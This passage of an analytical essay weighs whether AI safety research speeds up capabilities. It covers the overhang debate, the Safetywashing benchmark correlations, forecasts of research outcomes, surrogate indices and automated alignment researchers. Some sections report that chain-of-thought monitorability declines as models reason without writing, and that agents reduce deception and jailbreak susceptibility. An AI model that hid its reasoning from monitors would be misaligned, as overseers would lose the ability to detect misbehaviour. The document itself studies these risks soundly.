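The table also leaves out the effect on other safety projects, which each lose a month if the date comes a month earlier. Suppose developers have 11 other safety methods in use or about to be. In the first row, the research adds 11 months of use of the new method and removes one month from each of the others, so the net gain is zero. In the last row, it adds nothing and still removes 11 months in total.

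Christiano made a related estimate in 2023, in the comments under a forum post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He multiplied three guesses:

- A, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%;
- B, how much they speed up capabilities compared with people who work on capabilities directly, which he put at 10%;
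- C, how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, which he put at 10.

The product is 0.01 to 0.1, so the harm is 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. After some corrections, he settled on about 1%. He thought others in AI safety disagreed with him mainly about B. If A is 10% and B is 1, the harm equals the benefit, and if B is 10, the harm is ten times the benefit.

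C plays the same role as the eleven other methods in the example, because it reflects how much other useful work a lost month would cut short. Christiano expected C to rise as the world responded more to AI. But his formula has no dates, so it doesn't account for whether a method will be ready a year or a month before the dangerous systems.

### The overhang argument

The discussion so far has treated the earlier arrival of capabilities purely as a harm. Christiano argued that later benefits offset part of this harm. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He made the same argument about spending. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field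 that has held back its spending can increase it very quickly.

In his comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he gave a rough estimate that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because progress also depends on slower inputs such as better chips, growing investment and newly trained researchers. Similarly, if half of all growth in capability comes from better methods and half from hardware that arrives on a fixed schedule, then moving the methods forward by 12 months moves the final date forward by only six.

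Christiano also thought that time close to the danger is worth more than time now, because researchers can then study systems that show the problems they worry about. If the world loses a year now and gains half a year later, it breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. If a later year is worth three times as much, the early push does more good than harm.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* made a similar case. The commenter cared most about the time between when people roughly understand how to build AGI and when strong superintelligence arrives. They guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth something like 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping the systems people have built close to what is technically possible might help lengthen it. On this view, someone very worried about AI could still want its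 abilities drawn out early.

The Conjecture researchers objected that closing an overhang is the same thing as discovering capabilities faster, so the argument could be used to excuse almost any capabilities research. They added that each advance is a gamble because nobody has a good theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. They also thought that people gain money and prestige by finding arguments in favour of capabilities work, so such arguments should meet a much higher standard of evidence.

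Their main example was step-by-step prompting. They thought progress had slowed drastically because AI Dungeon players discovered the technique well before it was widely recognized. Christiano replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive.

The history of the technique supports each of them in part. The original GPT-3 already did much better with the right prompt, so a useful ability went unnoticed for a while. But the larger gains required a way to train models on written reasoning at scale. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company first saw results that made it confident of this in mid-2023, about 17 months after Wei and colleagues' paper. It's hard to say how much an earlier demonstration of the prompt would have shortened that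 wait.

Another commenter on the Conjecture post described two extremes. In the first, an overhang is the only thing holding back AGI, so closing it produces AGI immediately. In the second, AGI will arrive in exactly ten years whatever anyone does, and pressing a button makes five years of progress happen today, followed by five years of none. Pressing the button doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, and it lets researchers study the new systems up to five years earlier. Real cases lie somewhere between these, and the commenter thought they were usually closer to the first.

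### Does an early push compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that small early gains have large effects later. Its graph shows two rising curves. One gets a small boost near the start and reaches a lethal level of capability much sooner than the other.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that exponential growth doesn't behave like this. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, then

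dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

A push that raises C by 10% makes every later level of capability arrive ln(1.1)/k earlier. If C doubles every 12 months, that is about 1.65 months, the time the field would have taken to make the same 10% gain without the push. This shift is the same whether the push comes ten years or one year before the dangerous level.

The vertical gap between the curves grows. When the original curve reaches 100, the other is at 110, and when the original reaches 1,000, the other is at 1,100. But the second curve still reaches each level only 1.65 months sooner. Shah also pointed out that the "small" push in the graph equaled between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

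The Conjecture researchers answered that the graph was only an illustration, and offered another. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12.4 billion in ten years. Shah asked why the discovery would attract the same $2 billion if it came later. If all AI investment is growing by 20% a year and the discovery always adds the same percentage, the same discovery made five years later would attract about $5 billion, which would also grow to about $12.4 billion by the tenth year.

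Shah's rule also applies beyond exponential growth, whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. A push then just skips part of the curve, saving the time the field would have needed to cover it. If growth is faster than exponential, an early 10% push saves more months than a late one, because the growth rate is lower at the start. Automated research might produce such growth, though Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sketches how limits on doing research in parallel could slow or prevent it.

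An early push brings the date forward by more than the time it skips only if it also speeds up later progress. The Conjecture researchers claimed this too, saying that step-by-step reasoning made models look more impressive, which brought in attention and money sooner. If a push permanently raises the growth rate by 2%, an early push is worse than a later one, because a level of capability that was five years away arrives about 1.2 months sooner, and one that was ten years away arrives about 2.4 months sooner.

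There is little evidence on which effect is larger. A commenter who worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, said that in preliminary results from AI and other fields, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, it counts against both the claim that early gains speed up later progress and Christiano's claim that they slow it down. But the data were limited and the group had done no rigorous statistics.

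Christiano therefore has to assume that someone would have found the ability anyway, that finding it early doesn't attract enough new money to cancel the later slowdown, and that people will make good use of the time they get back. The Conjecture researchers have to assume either that the ability could have stayed hidden for a long time or that early gains permanently speed up the field. RLHF fits the first assumption of Christiano's overhang argument well, since its commercial value made it likely that someone would develop it. It fits the second less well, since ChatGPT drew so much investment.

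They disagreed less about whether faster AI progress was good or bad overall. Christiano thought it had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and the Conjecture researchers put the change at about GPT-2, so by 2023 both thought it was harmful. Both also worried more about people who deliberately advance AI in the name of safety than about the side effects of ordinary safety research.

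### Readable reasoning, a late benefit that may not last

Step-by-step reasoning has also had a safety benefit, because people can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This became much more useful once developers trained models to do their hardest thinking in writing. In a mid-2025 paper, Pachocki and others called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI has also said that reading it helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. The 2025 paper came about three and a half years after Wei and colleagues' paper, and less than a year after o1 showed how much written reasoning could raise test scores.

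In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI had found its models poor at deliberately changing what they wrote while reasoning. OpenAI considered this encouraging. Six months later, it reported that monitorability, roughly how well people can detect misbehaviour in a model, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a further decline in the next version.

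OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. One reason is that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The study relies on indirect measures, which it describes as imperfect. If its conclusion is right, ordinary progress in capability will gradually remove the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning, a safety benefit that earlier progress created.

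The 36-month example assumes that a method keeps working once it is ready. Suppose instead that the method is ready at month 36 and stops working at month 44, and dangerous systems arrive at month 48. Developers have had eight months to use it and may have fixed some problems, but it no longer works when they need it most.

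## What can a score given at publication tell?

Within weeks of a safety finding's publication, a reviewer can test the method, ask experts about it, or have an AI model forecast its effects. These checks give some information about the finding's current effect on models, but reviewers have very little data connecting that to its effect two or three years later.

### Testing the method on general benchmarks

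The most direct check is to apply the method to a model and compare the model's scores on general benchmarks before and after. Suppose a method for reducing flattery raises a model's score on 1,000 general questions from 70% to 72%. The standard error of each score, roughly the typical size of its random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2 points, so the gain could easily be luck. Asking the same questions both times reduces this error, but training adds more, because two runs of the same method produce slightly different models.

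Skilled researchers check for this kind of noise. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well people and AI models design machine learning experiments. The strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Automated researchers that run their own capability checks are therefore likely to raise some false alarms and miss some effects.

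Even a precise result covers only the model, the benchmarks and the use that the reviewer chose. Several standard tests would not have shown InstructGPT's main benefit. Some findings, including most in interpretability, explain a model without changing it, so the reviewer can't compare its performance before and after.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A reviewer can also ask whether a paper's safety measure actually measures general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this for many popular safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

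They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put these on a common scale, and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

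ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. ρ ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
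| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on the model's safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

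For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be used for safetywashing. They treated correlations below 40% as low, and warned that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

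The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error both reflect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers, while the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations describe benchmarks, but a reviewer has to score a finding. A method can greatly raise a model's general ability even if its inventors tested it on a benchmark with no link to capability. It can also do little for general ability when the benchmark is closely linked to capability. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, even though it mostly reflects accuracy when they compare different models. They don't think the field can rely on researchers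 to hold the model constant, since later work has often ignored such norms.

A reviewer can learn more from the correlation by also testing the method itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of general accuracy across existing models goes with two extra points on a safety benchmark. If a new method adds three points to accuracy and ten to the safety score, greater capability would account for about six of the ten, and the other four may be a distinct safety gain. The three-point gain in accuracy is what matters to someone worried about capability effects.

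The figures also have wide margins of error. Even if the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one of anywhere from about 0% to 70%. Models from the same developer are not independent. The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a test built from examples that fooled the language models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. They recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

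### Asking experts

Experts might foresee effects that benchmark results don't reveal. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on something easier than predicting an effect on capabilities years ahead. They described two methods for the same goal, such as getting past a model's safeguards, and asked the experts which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

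Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing took part, 68% of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, about as often as a coin toss. Picking the most accurate person on each topic after seeing the results raised this only to 60%. When the more mathematically complex method was the worse one, its complexity often misled people.

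The test used only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The researchers also chose the pairs to be challenging. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a panel can predict how well a method will work after reading the paper for a few minutes.

Experts may still be able to tell which results they can predict. In *SciPredict*, a 2026 test on experiments in the natural sciences, human experts were right only about 20% of the time overall. They also rated how feasible each prediction was, and they were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and 80% of the time on those they considered feasible. If reviewers of safety research are similar, a scoring form should let them decline to answer, and readers should give little weight to an average that includes everyone's guesses.

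### Asking models

AI models can now do better than those experts. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts judged and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. The trained system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas (63.6%), though that is a small sample.

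Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. After training on past results in language processing, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. They showed each pair of methods in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

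The advantage did not carry over to other fields. On comparisons from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A forecaster trained on ordinary benchmark results may do no better on safety findings, which often concern things no public leaderboard measures.

Choosing the better of two methods also doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how much modifications to small machine learning programs would change their performance. Three of the five had proposed and run the 288 modifications, half meant to help and half to hurt, and these three showed no sign of favouring their own ideas when forecasting. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly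 82% of the time, and its forecasts had an R² of 0.49 with the results (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

When large changes occurred, all five models had predicted smaller ones. Some of this underestimation, which Bansal and colleagues treat as systematic, is unavoidable, because a forecaster who makes the best use of limited information will give forecasts less extreme than the outcomes. If such a forecaster's predictions are plotted against the outcomes, the slope of the best-fitting line equals R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, a little above its R² of 0.49, so by this standard its forecasts were slightly too extreme. A reviewer who relies on such forecasts will seldom see a large effect predicted at its true size.

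Jaffe and Sherburn ran a related test with 1,173 more substantial experiments and showed each model the earlier results from the same project. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the minimum that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

More background reading may not make forecasts much more accurate. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents proposed small follow-ups to recent papers and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set. After their own searching and reading, the agents did not forecast measurably better than the same model did when it saw only the original paper and the experimental plan. Each condition ran once, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

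In all these studies, someone had already specified the experiment. A forecaster of capability effects has to guess which experiment another group will think of later, on which model and for what purpose. In 2022, it would have been reasonable to ask a system like the ones studied whether H3 would beat an older state space model, but much harder for it to predict from the induction heads paper that somebody would design H3.

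Forecasts of citations reach further ahead, because nobody has to name the experiment. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. It was right about 83% of the time, including for papers published after its training data ended. But a paper can attract many citations without making any model more capable. *PreScience* (2026) also grades citation forecasts only on the first 12 months after publication, less than a third of the time that preference training took to show its effect on language models.

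### No effect, or no effect yet

Waiting a few months before scoring helps less than one might expect, because at month three a finding that will never affect capabilities looks the same as one whose effect is two years away. Statisticians call it censoring when the observer stops watching before the event has had time to happen.

Suppose 10% of safety findings will eventually have a capability effect. Suppose also that the lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of 24 months, which means that an effect that hasn't yet appeared is equally likely to appear in any coming month. The probability that an effect is still on its way after t months of silence is

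P(effect | silence) = 0.1e^(−t/24) / [0.1e^(−t/24) + 0.9].

Out of 1,000 findings, 100 will have an effect, but only about 12 of those effects will have appeared by month three. Of the 988 findings that have shown no effect by then, 88 (8.9%) will still have one later. Three months without an effect therefore lowers the probability by only about one percentage point, from 10%. After 24 months, 937 findings will have shown no effect, and 37 of them (3.9%) will still have one later.

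If effects need time to develop, the lack of an early effect is even weaker evidence that a paper will never have one. The last column of the table assumes that no effect can appear in the first six months, because other researchers must first read the paper and build on it. The average lag is still 24 months.

| Months of silence | Probability of a later effect | The same, if no effect can appear before month six |
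|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 10% |
| 6 | 8.0% | 10% |
| 12 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| 24 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 36 | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Accuracy is a poor way to judge an early score when most findings have no effect. A reviewer who rated every silent finding harmless at month three would be correct about 91% of the time but would miss 88 of the 100 findings that mattered.

The 10% starting probability and the 24-month average lag are both assumptions. If the average lag were 48 months, two years without a visible effect would lower the probability only to 6.3%.

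### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Companies and medical researchers face the same problem, and often use a surrogate measure, something they can measure now in place of an outcome known only later. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, describes a more elaborate version called a surrogate index. Analysts predict the later outcome from one or more early measures and other facts about each case.

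For example, suppose records of old safety findings showed that 30% of those that raised general benchmarks at publication later had a wider capability effect, compared with 5% of the rest. If 20 of 100 new findings raise the benchmarks, the index predicts (20 × 0.30) + (80 × 0.05) = 10 with later effects. (The figures are again invented.)

This works only if the early measure carries all of the finding's influence on the late outcome. Prentice set out this condition for a single surrogate in 1989. For a safety finding, it requires

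P(late effect | early score, finding) = P(late effect | early score).

An early score is enough for a forecast only if also knowing which finding produced it would not improve the forecast. The study of induction heads does not meet this condition. It changed no model, so its benchmark score at publication would have been zero, the same as for a method that failed. It influenced later models through an idea for a test, and no benchmark at the time could measure that contribution.

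Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measures to capture more of the ways a treatment can affect the late outcome. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this approach is simple and widely used, but it can fail if something unobserved affects both the early measures and the late outcome. In AI research, a laboratory's fame could have this effect. A famous group may tune its method more carefully, which raises the early score, and other developers may be more likely to adopt its work regardless of the score. The early score would then seem to predict adoption better than it does.

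In the worst case, a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the later outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a website change might increase activity this week but drive people away over the year.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions behind Athey and colleagues' method. The first is that no unobserved factor affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. Experimenters usually ensure this by assigning treatments at random. The second is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new.

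In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,098 test groups from 200 Netflix experiments to see whether 14 days of data led to the same conclusions as measuring the effect at day 63. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the full data showed to be worth launching. So even with hundreds of experiments and a wait of only nine weeks, an early measure missed many of these changes.

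A longer wait does not in itself rule out a useful early estimate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing a policy by its short-term revenue alone did no detectably better than leaving things as they were. The index worked because the researchers could learn from past data how early behaviour related to later revenue, and then wait to check whether they were right.

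Nobody has the equivalent for AI safety findings, because researchers can't withhold a published paper from half of the world's developers the way Netflix can withhold a change from some of its users. The link between early scores and later effects may also change as AI does more of the research, so old findings could be a poor guide to new ones.

The four histories can't fill this gap, because all four results had an effect and so provide no information on how often a high score is a false alarm. They are also weak evidence of how often a score identifies results that do have an effect, because a score that identifies only half of them would still identify four in a row about 6% of the time.

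### Scoring the four histories on their publication dates

The histories can at least show how particular measures fail. The table lists the warning a reviewer would probably have gotten by using each measure when the finding first appeared.

| Finding | General benchmarks, before and after | Correlation of its safety measure with capability | Experts reading it closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, June 2017 | For games, but not for language | None available | Yes |
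| Step-by-step prompting, July 2020 | Yes, with GPT-3 and the right test | Does not apply | Possibly |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | No | None available | Weak |
| AI feedback, December 2022 | Probably not | No, and falsely reassuring | Yes |

A reviewer in 2017 could have seen that preference training beat conventional training at Enduro. No test could have shown what it would do for chatbots, since the language models it later improved did not yet exist. MT-Bench, whose scores correlate closely with general capability, came years later. The clearest warning of this later effect was in the paper, which listed wider use of reinforcement learning among its aims.

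Step-by-step prompting is the strongest example in favor of testing results at publication. Anyone with access to GPT-3 in July 2020 could have run the comparison that Kojima and colleagues later made, though a tester who had only GPT-2 would have found no benefit. Experts might have noticed the idea's promise, but the results in the early posts were hard to reproduce.

The induction heads paper offered no method to apply to a model. Ren and colleagues left transparency research out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. An expert could have noticed that the paper linked the heads to in-context learning, a valuable ability, and asked whether designs without attention lacked such heads. Fu and colleagues asked this and had an answer within ten months.

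The correlation measure does worst on AI feedback. Constitutional AI aimed to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests without being evasive. The three closest benchmarks in *Safetywashing* test whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and all were negatively correlated with capability. A reviewer using that result would have correctly judged Constitutional AI's goal to be quite distinct from capability, but the paper's effect on capability came from its procedure. Someone who thought of replacing the principles about harm with others could have seen the procedure's wider use immediately, and Bai and colleagues had pointed it out themselves.

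A close reading seems to do better here than Wen and colleagues' experts did, partly because it is easier to see that a procedure would work for another purpose than to predict which of two methods will perform better. But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Many papers suggest wide uses that never come about, and a reviewer who treated every such remark as a warning would have flagged debate and iterated amplification too.

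The table has no model forecasts because no model in 2017 or 2020 could have made useful ones. Scoring the old papers with a current model wouldn't test its ability to forecast, because its training data covers later developments such as ChatGPT. A fair test would have to use findings published after the model's training data ended, then wait several years to see their effect.

### What a weak score is good for

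A defender of early scoring can reply that a score can be useful without meeting Prentice's condition. Reviewers who can examine only some findings closely just need a score that ranks the findings better than chance.

Bansal and colleagues give a simple formula for how good the candidate with the highest score is likely to be. If scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution and there are many candidates, its lead over the average candidate is, on average, √R² times that of the true best candidate. This ratio is 70% when R² is 0.49, and still 20% when R² is only 0.04, a nearly useless forecast by most standards.

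The same reasoning applies to finding capability effects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety findings will have a capability effect, and an early score flags 30% of those and 15% of the others. It flags 165 findings, of which 30, or 18%, will have an effect. Reviewers who chose 165 findings at random would catch about 16. With the score, they catch nearly twice as many for the same amount of work.

This supports using weak scores to decide what to examine first, but not to declare the remaining findings safe. In the example, 70 of the 100 effects come from the 835 unflagged findings, so an unflagged finding still has an 8.4% chance of having an effect, only slightly below the 10% the reviewers started with.

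The reply also assumes that the score ranks findings on late effects better than chance, and checking this requires findings whose outcomes are known. If the reviewers followed 200 findings to the end, a score this good would typically give 6 effects among the 33 flagged findings and 14 among the other 167. That difference could still be due to luck, but with 1,000 findings, luck would be very unlikely to explain it.

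## What happens when automated agents produce findings faster than their effects can be seen?

AI agents can now produce safety findings by the thousand, but reviewers may still have to wait years before they can check their scores against outcomes. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates safety experiments with little human direction. Anthropic published two large studies of such agents in 2026. The cost of automated research is also falling quickly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents wrote 117 papers for about $1,000, or $9 each, compared with about $1,040 each for an earlier automated system.

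### Nine agents on one problem

The first Anthropic study, from April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

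PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong student would score 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and results, and reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

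The winning method carried over to two other tasks, with PGRs of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

The success did not carry over to production. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training infrastructure and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking the model for a single choice between A and B was too crude a way to elicit its judgements. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its earlier PGR as 0.78. Neither account describes a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

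A success in production would probably itself have been a capability effect, because a method that trains a strong model to predict people's preferences from poor labels would also give developers better reward models for less money.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Other agents repair specific faults in finished models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) gave an agent one example of a bad answer. The agent generated similar requests, some harmful and some harmless, and tried different mixtures as training data. The model's score on an outside test of sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) fell from 68% to 42%, where lower is better.

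In August 2026, Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), applied automated research to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours per run. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agent then received scores on three to five safety benchmarks and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers scored roughly 150 for each failure.

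The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

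The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of the ten failures. The released model closed 72%, though Anthropic's full training aims to fix far more than the audit covers. Still, when agents run their experiments on a developer's next model, the developer could adopt a finding within days.

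### A check for losses

A programme that produces this many methods needs an automatic check for changes in capability. Chen and colleagues had one, but it covered only losses.

They tested each trained model on 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge at college level), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). To stop agents from making a model safer by making it useless, they rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the original model's interval.

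Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a loose test even for losses. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, the 95% interval extends about 6.4 points either way, because 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) is about 0.064. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

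IFEval scores fell for all ten methods chosen for reporting, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check. But if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would drop only about once in a thousand times. Some of the methods share a starting model, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said in its results that the chosen methods preserved general capability, while the later version says they "largely" preserved it.

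The check set no upper limit on MMLU scores, so a method that raised them by 20 points would have passed. Scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten reported methods. That eases concerns about damage, but anyone worried about capability externalities would want to look more closely at the increases.

A3 had the same gap. Its agent aimed to keep losses on capability tests within 1% but had no limit on gains. After the sycophancy training, the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 31.5% to 33.5%. With a margin of 2.3 points on each score, this could easily be luck, but no rule would have prompted a second look at a larger rise. In the August study's stated limitations, Anthropic likewise warns that accepted methods may have degraded capabilities the researchers did not measure, but does not mention that they may have improved some.

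Researchers could make the check two-sided without further testing by also flagging any model whose interval lies entirely above the original's. With so few questions, though, they would notice only gains of more than about 11 to 13 points. To detect a 2-point gain reliably, they would need roughly 8,000 questions per benchmark.

Even a precise two-sided check would miss an effect that comes from someone else's later use of the procedure. One such procedure is the agents' best method for reducing sycophancy. They used activation steering to push a model's internal state away from a direction associated with flattery, then trained the original model to match the steered version. In separate runs, agents restricted to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the safety gap. Agents that could also train the model to match a copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%.

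Little in this procedure is specific to sycophancy. Another developer might try steering a model towards more careful reasoning and training on the result, much as developers replaced the harmlessness principles in Constitutional AI with other goals. Nobody has shown that this would make a strong model more capable. If it did, the MMLU score of the 2-billion-parameter model in the sycophancy experiment would not have predicted the gain.

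### How the backlog grows

Someone who wants to know about late effects has to keep each finding open until its resolution, when either an effect has appeared or an agreed closing date has passed without one. The number of open cases follows from Little's law, a result about queues:

open cases = findings per month × average months to resolution.

The law holds for any steady flow, however the waiting times vary around their average.

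| Findings per month | Average months to resolution | Open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 500 | 24 | 12,000 |
| 500 | 12 | 6,000 |
| 500 | 34 | 17,000 |

A small team can keep 120 findings in mind and notice when a new paper uses one of them, but nobody can do that with 12,000. Agents could easily produce 500 findings a month. Chen and colleagues' ten main runs each produced about 150 scored methods, and all ten would fit into three weeks even if run one after another.

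Hiring more reviewers would not shorten this queue, because each case stays open until other people build on a method or train a larger model. Faster capabilities research could shorten the wait, but the third row shows that halving it would still leave 6,000 cases.

An average of 24 months may also be too optimistic. Suppose only 10% of findings ever have an effect, with an average lag of 24 months, and findings with no visible effect are closed 36 months after publication. The other 90% then stay open for the full 36 months, so the average time to resolution rises to about 35 months and the backlog to about 17,000. An earlier closing date would shrink the backlog, but it would also close some findings before their effects appear.

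### What a scorer can learn in six months

A scoring system improves by comparing its scores with what happened. In a new programme, very little has happened yet. If findings arrive steadily and their lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of τ months, the share of eventual effects that have appeared T months after the programme starts is

1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

This counts only effects of findings already published. With τ at 24 months and T at 6 months, the share is about 11.5%. It is this low because the average finding is only three months old. The table is based on 500 findings a month, 10% of which will eventually have an effect.

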